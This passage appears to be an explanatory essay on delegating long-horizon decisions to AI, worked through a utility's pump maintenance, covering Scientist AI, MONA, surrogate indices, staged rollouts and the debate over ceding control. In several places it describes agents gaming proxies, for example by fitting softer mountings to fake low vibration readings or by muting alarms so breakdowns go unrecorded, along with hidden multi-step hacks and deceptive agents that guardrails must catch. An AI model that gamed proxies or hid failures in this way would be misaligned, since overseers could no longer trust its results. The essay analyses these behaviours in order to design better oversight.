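MONA limits the goals an agent can learn. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes Scientist AI, a system that understands causes but has no goals. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Richens and Everitt proved that a robust agent must have a causal model, but their theorem doesn't imply that a system with a causal model must be an agent.

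*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. The training data distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses that prediction. A causal influence diagram of this training has no path from a prediction through the world to the training reward.

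The system could still become dangerous by chance during training. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours such a pattern.

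These claims are supported by arguments rather than measurements. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, says that the safety case rests on assumptions, and it proposes experiments to test them. The paper also specifies what the training-data labeling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, which is its main gap for delayed effects. If no record shows that worn seals fail after four months, an honest predictor may rate cancelling a service as harmless, and a guardrail based on it would allow the cancellation.

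Another difficulty is that a prediction can change its own outcome. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a prediction as an intervention, so the predictor can estimate what would happen after each prediction it might publish. If several would come true, a separate program chooses among them by criteria that people can inspect. If none would, as with the hospital's forecasts for asthma patients, the program chooses one that would be close to correct.

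A predictor also becomes part of an agent when a program queries it for the best action and then carries out the answer. If the query is for the option that leads to the lowest cost in the log, the correct answer is to mute the alarm. But a manager can also ask whether breakdowns would then go unrecorded. They would, and the predictor has no goal that hiding this would serve. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee does not extend to agents built on the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one component and adds independent verification and operational controls.

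### What limits on foresight cost

Short-sighted training can cause the delayed harms that foresight would prevent. Suppose the manager believes that a service saves only $200 in breakdown costs, not $700. Under MONA, the agent's reward for servicing a pump is then −$400 + $200 = −$200, so it skips the service. The utility loses $300 per pump, or $60,000 a year across 200 pumps. Ordinary training on true costs could eventually correct the manager's mistake, but MONA trains the agent to repeat it.

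A short horizon can also give an agent a reason to cheat, as the fixed end date did in the coffee market. A short horizon is therefore safer only if the agent can't delay the bad consequences of its actions until after the horizon ends.

Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model may learn to plan within its own reasoning even if training never rewards distant results. They accept that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks but can't rule them out, because a model may, for example, have picked up long-term aims from human text.

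Competition may be the most serious obstacle. A company that uses MONA gives up profitable strategies that no overseer would have predicted, which its competitors can still find by training on real outcomes. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading laboratories still favour autonomous agents because of pressure for quick profits and lower costs. A guardrail is expensive too. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so someone has to train it on the scale of the leading models, but LawZero started with $30 million.

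A legal limit on long-term planners would remove part of this disadvantage by binding every developer in its jurisdiction, but developers elsewhere would still gain from longer planning horizons. The utility gives up less than an AI company would, because its engineers already know that servicing pumps prevents breakdowns. They can reward the agent for a service in January without waiting to see which pumps fail.

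## Deciding what to delegate and how long to watch it

Pump maintenance consists of many separate decisions, and the utility can delegate some and keep the rest. For each decision, the system can have one of three roles. It can advise, leaving the choice to a person. It can act within limits, carrying out its choices without asking as long as they stay inside the guardrails. Or it can act alone, with nobody checking individual choices, although the utility keeps a log and can switch the system off.

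### Sorting the decisions

The role should depend on whether the utility can undo the decision, how long its effects take to appear, and whether anyone can measure them.

| Decision | Can the utility undo it? | Effects appear after | Can it measure them? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order seal kits | yes, by ordering fewer | 2 weeks | yes, by counting stock | act alone |
| Skip a pump's yearly service | partly | 3 to 12 months | yes, against similar pumps | act within limits |
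| Close a valve on a burst main | no, homes lose water at once | minutes | yes | act within limits |
| Raise the water pressure | the setting, but not the wear on the pipes | decades | hardly | advise |
| Sell a reserve well | no | the next severe drought | only when it is too late | advise |

The test is whether the utility can still undo the effects when somebody notices them. Being able to reinstate a cancelled service at any time makes the decision look safer than it is. If the utility cancels all 200 services in January, the 35 extra breakdowns come at a rate of about four a month from April to December. If it notices two months after they begin and the crews need two more months to catch up, about 16 of the 35 will already have happened.

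Ordering seal kits is a good decision to delegate completely, because a mistake does little harm and shows up within weeks, while checking every order would take staff time. Someone should still look at the weekly stock levels now and then, because swings may not show up in the totals. Closing a valve is irreversible for the homes that lose water, but the street floods while the system waits for a person. The system can therefore act on its own, with a fixed list of mains it may never close, such as the one that supplies the hospital.

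No test before the drought can show that the system's judgement about the reserve well is good. The system can still be a useful adviser, because it may point out an effect the managers overlooked. But an approval step adds little if the person approving has no information beyond what the system has. A manager who approves 200 cancellations in two minutes has in practice let the system act alone.

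An opinion piece from NDTV Profit suggests a similar starting point, giving AI more freedom in low-stakes, reversible tasks and tighter constraints where decisions affect rights, livelihoods or safety. It also warns that these limits will be hard to maintain, because companies may gain an advantage by delegating more.

### Comparing the system with whoever decides now

An agent should take over a decision only if it does at least as well as the person or rule that makes it now. For the yearly services, that rule could be to service only the heavy-duty pumps, which costs $200,000 a year. An agent that costs $210,000 would be worse, however well it explains its decisions. For the reserve well, a manager now decides, and like the agent, the manager can't foresee the next drought.

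Philosophers call an agent clueless if it cannot predict some ethically important consequences of its actions. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which she helps an old lady across the road and delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a different child as a result, so her favour affects everything those children ever do.

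Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. Any distant effect is as likely to follow from helping as from walking on, so these effects cancel out when she compares the expected results. Friederich thinks exact equality is too strict a condition, since helping the lady does make it more likely that Greaves will one day meet her son. He requires only that we have no reason to think the unforeseeable effects of one action would be substantially better than those of the other.

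Complex cluelessness, where there are reasons on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them, is harder to dismiss. In another of Greaves's examples, a donation saves a child from malaria and may also affect the size of the population. There are reasonable arguments that the population effect is good and that it is bad. It could be larger than the benefit to the child, but a randomised trial of the donation would not measure it.

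The utility faces both kinds. Skipping a service might change whom a mechanic marries, but nobody can use that to make the decision, so it should drop out of the comparison. But if the system takes over all the planning, the engineers may lose their skills over ten years, or they may gain time for harder problems. A confident forecast from an AI system or a manager would not settle which will happen.

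Friederich links this difference to how sensitive a causal relation is to background conditions. A chance meeting depends on countless details, while worn seals cause breakdowns whatever the weather and whoever does the repairs. Cluelessness is usually complex when there is reason to expect robust but unforeseen effects. He allows for exceptions, such as a traveller at an unmarked fork who has no reason to prefer either road, even though her choice will decide whether she catches her boat.

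The utility can apply the distinction in its simulator by varying the weather, the crew rota and the order of jobs. The comparison between the agent and the rule should include effects that keep their direction in nearly every run and leave out those that small changes keep reversing.

In response to complex cluelessness, Greaves recommends choosing actions mainly for their expected long-term consequences. Friederich disagrees, arguing that serious attempts to shape the distant future are especially hard to predict and prone to backfire. If he is right, a longer horizon improves an agent's decisions only as far as someone can forecast at least the direction of the effects.

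### Limits on decisions whose results are still unknown

A monthly cap gives less protection than it seems to when effects come late. If the agent cancels the 10 services a month it is allowed, it will have cancelled 120 by the end of the first year, before the utility knows the full result of most of them. At 0.175 extra breakdowns each, those cancellations lead to 21 extra breakdowns, which cost $84,000.

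A better guardrail caps the number of cancelled services whose year is not yet over. With a limit of 20, the utility risks 3.5 extra breakdowns, or $14,000, plus any effect of the repairs on later services. The limit also means that a good agent can save at most $8,000 in service fees over the same period. The budget limit in the Beer Game also capped a total rather than each order.

The utility can also require the agent to consult an explicit simulation. Its scheduling software would reject any cancellation without a forecast from the simulator. The forecast would state how many breakdowns to expect, when to expect them, and what early reading would contradict the forecast, such as high vibration in March. If that reading appears, the agent goes back to advising until an engineer has found out why.

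This exposes errors in the world model before the breakdowns begin. But an agent that searches a simulator for the cheapest plan will tend to find plans whose costs the simulator leaves out. If the simulator doesn't model alarms, for example, a plan that mutes them gets no penalty. Engineers should be most suspicious of plans that score far better than the current rule in the simulator. Under MONA, the engineers' forecasts would also shape the agent's training.

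### Leaving one group on the old schedule

Online platforms have a lot of experience with late effects, because they run thousands of experiments a year, most lasting a few weeks, and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Some platforms withhold a change from a randomly chosen group of users for months or years, then compare them with users who received it.

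Facebook gave one of these groups a feed with fewer quality filters, such as the one against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than the rest by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A one-month test would have made the filters look like a mistake. Similarly, when Facebook cut less relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

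The experts thought such reversals were rare and mostly confined to a few areas, including content quality and pricing. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the one after two months 95% of the time. This is only partly reassuring for the utility, since two months is shorter than any delay between a missed service and a breakdown. Platforms also end clearly harmful experiments early, so they know less about how harmful changes develop.

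Suppose the utility keeps 50 randomly chosen pumps on the old schedule and gives the agent the other 150. After a year, the utility could detect a difference of about $570 per pump in breakdown costs. An agent that skipped every service would raise these costs by $700 per pump, so the utility would probably detect the failure. Detecting a difference of $100 would take more than 2,000 pumps in each group. The comparison is therefore useful for catching serious failures but a poor way to choose between two decent agents.

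The groups also have to be separate, which they aren't if the pumps share a repair crew. If the agent's cancellations cause breakdowns, the repairs take crew hours away from the untreated pumps. Both groups then get worse, so the difference between them understates the harm. Giving the untreated pumps their own crew would prevent this. Leaving a group untreated can also be unethical, as with the pneumonia patients.

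### Predicting the late outcome from early measurements

Waiting a year for every answer is expensive, so it is tempting to use a proxy measure such as vibration. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several proxies into one prediction. Their method uses two sets of data. In the experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and what the early measurements were, but not the late outcome. In older records, they know the early measurements and the late outcome, but not necessarily the treatment. Write S for the early measurements, X for facts fixed before the treatment and Y for the late outcome. Then

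surrogate index = average Y in the older records, for given S and X

estimated effect = average index with treatment − average index without it

For example, suppose the older records show that among pumps with the same duty, each extra unit of vibration in March goes with 0.05 more breakdowns over the year, and each extra gram of metal in the oil with 0.025 more. In a new trial, skipping the service raises vibration by 2 units and metal by 3 grams. The estimated effect is

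2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.025 = 0.175 extra breakdowns per pump

The utility would have this answer in March instead of December. It is correct under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the trial assigned the services at random, or the analysis adjusts for everything that influenced who got one.
- Surrogacy: the early measurements carry the whole effect, so that once S and X are known, the treatment gives no further information about Y.
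- Comparability: the same measurements lead to the same average outcome in the trial as in the older records.

Surrogacy fails if a service also prevents breakdowns in a way the sensors don't detect. If mechanics tighten the electrical contacts and this prevents another 0.05 breakdowns per pump, the true effect is 0.225, and the index misses more than a fifth of it. Athey and colleagues give the example of class size, which may affect pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores don't capture. They also point out that the two datasets can't reveal such a failure, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

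A hidden confounder can also bias the estimate. Suppose an unstable power supply makes some pumps vibrate and also burns out their motors. The older records then exaggerate how many breakdowns the utility can prevent by reducing vibration. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that the error can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, so that a change that raises short-term engagement is predicted to retain more users when it actually retains fewer. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

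For AI agents, comparability may be the weakest assumption, because an agent that is rewarded for improving a proxy has a reason to do so without improving the outcome the proxy stands for. One of the platform experts described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Similarly, a maintenance agent could fit softer mountings that lower the vibration reading by 2 units without reducing the wear, and the index would wrongly predict 0.10 fewer breakdowns. The utility should keep the proxies it uses for oversight out of the agent's reward.

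The method has worked well in some real cases. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job training programme at four sites in California, where they had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside, used the other sites to learn how the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records related to long-term results, and then predicted Riverside's. The prediction came close to the measured effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index matched the effect on a company's 18-month revenue after one month of data. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

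Pumps are a harder case than job training. Early employment is a short-term version of later employment, and the platform experts found such measures hard to improve on. Missed services cause no extra breakdowns in the first three months, so the utility can't use early breakdowns to predict later ones and must rely on vibration and metal as proxies. It would need at least one full-year trial to check these proxies. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for validating a proxy.

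A bad reading can still justify stopping an agent early, since the utility can resume the trial later. But stopping early can also end a change that would have turned out well, as it would have with the Facebook notifications.

### Making each stage longer than the delay

Developers often release a system in stages so that problems affect few people at first. This fails if the stages are shorter than the time a harm takes to appear. Suppose a vendor gives a maintenance agent to 1% of its customers and doubles the share every week. If the agent causes a harm that takes eight weeks to appear, every customer will have the agent before anyone sees the harm.

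| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers exposed | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% | 100% | 100% |

The first customers notice the harm in week 8, a week after the agent has reached everyone. If the release starts with a share s, doubles every g weeks and causes a harm that appears after D weeks, the share exposed by then is

s × 2^(D/g), up to 100%

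To keep exposure to 10% by the time a problem appears, the vendor could double the share no faster than every 2.4 weeks, and exposure would keep rising while someone worked out what had gone wrong. It is safer to hold each stage until its results are in. If each stage needs eight weeks for problems to appear and two for analysis, stages of 1% and 10% take 20 weeks before full release. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days only because the flattery was visible immediately.

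A stage also has to be large enough for its results to be informative. One per cent of the utility's pumps is two pumps, too few to learn anything from their breakdowns. The utility could start with 50 pumps for 13 months, the horizon it took from its causal map. If the results are good, the agent would get 100 more, and the last 50 would stay on the old schedule.

The utility should decide in advance when to stop. Suppose it halts the first stage at the 14th breakdown. If the pumps fail independently, an agent that services all 50 will reach that number by bad luck about 4% of the time, and one that skips every service will reach it 88% of the time. But an agent that sensibly services only the heavy-duty pumps will also reach it about 11% of the time, so an engineer should look at the causes of the breakdowns before rejecting the agent. As in the simulator, monitoring has to continue for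 13 months after the agent's last decision.

A vendor may replace the underlying model several times in 13 months. Sigerson and colleagues describe this problem: when a product keeps changing during an experiment, the result reflects the whole sequence of versions. The utility can ask the vendor to freeze the version for each stage, but it then goes without improvements for a year. Otherwise, it should repeat the causal, temporal and closed-loop tests on every new version, and return to 50 pumps if the model's behaviour changes.

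### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must accept interruption and shutdown, use only the access a task needs, and stop working when their authorisation expires. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model must fail a task if finishing it would break a rule.

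Under Microsoft's draft code, a model judging a possible harm should consider its likelihood, severity, scale and reversibility, and how directly the request would contribute to it. Help Net Security's list of these factors does not include how long the harm would take to occur, and considering directness could lead a model to discount harms that arrive through a long causal chain. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes planned tests of whether a model refuses to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user and avoids unsupported causal claims. The published examples are artificial conversations, which can't show how a model behaves over months. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

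*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show the cars are safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke against a handover. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

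Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that some automation may need to slow down or stop, such as when it threatens severe job losses or AI develops its successors without adequate supervision. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, including one in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should go to AI.

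The comparison with cars is persuasive for decisions with quick results. A crash is visible at once, and cars drive enough miles to produce reliable statistics. Nobody could collect similar statistics on selling reserve wells without waiting through many droughts, so the case for delegating is weakest for decisions whose effects come latest. Amodei's distinction doesn't remove this difficulty, because raising the water pressure is a task in his sense even though it harms people decades later.

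Dario Amodei's main objection to AI government applies even if the AI is accurate. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as arguing that efficiency would not justify rule by AI, just as it would not justify autocracy. By this argument, an elected council should decide which districts lose water in a drought, even if an AI system could predict the result of every option perfectly.

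The law does not yet settle much of this. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed this and the other high-risk requirements. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. Companies must already tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Neither duty requires anyone to monitor the late effects of a decision. High-risk systems in service before the new dates come under the postponed rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although separate provisions cover systems meant for public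 authorities.
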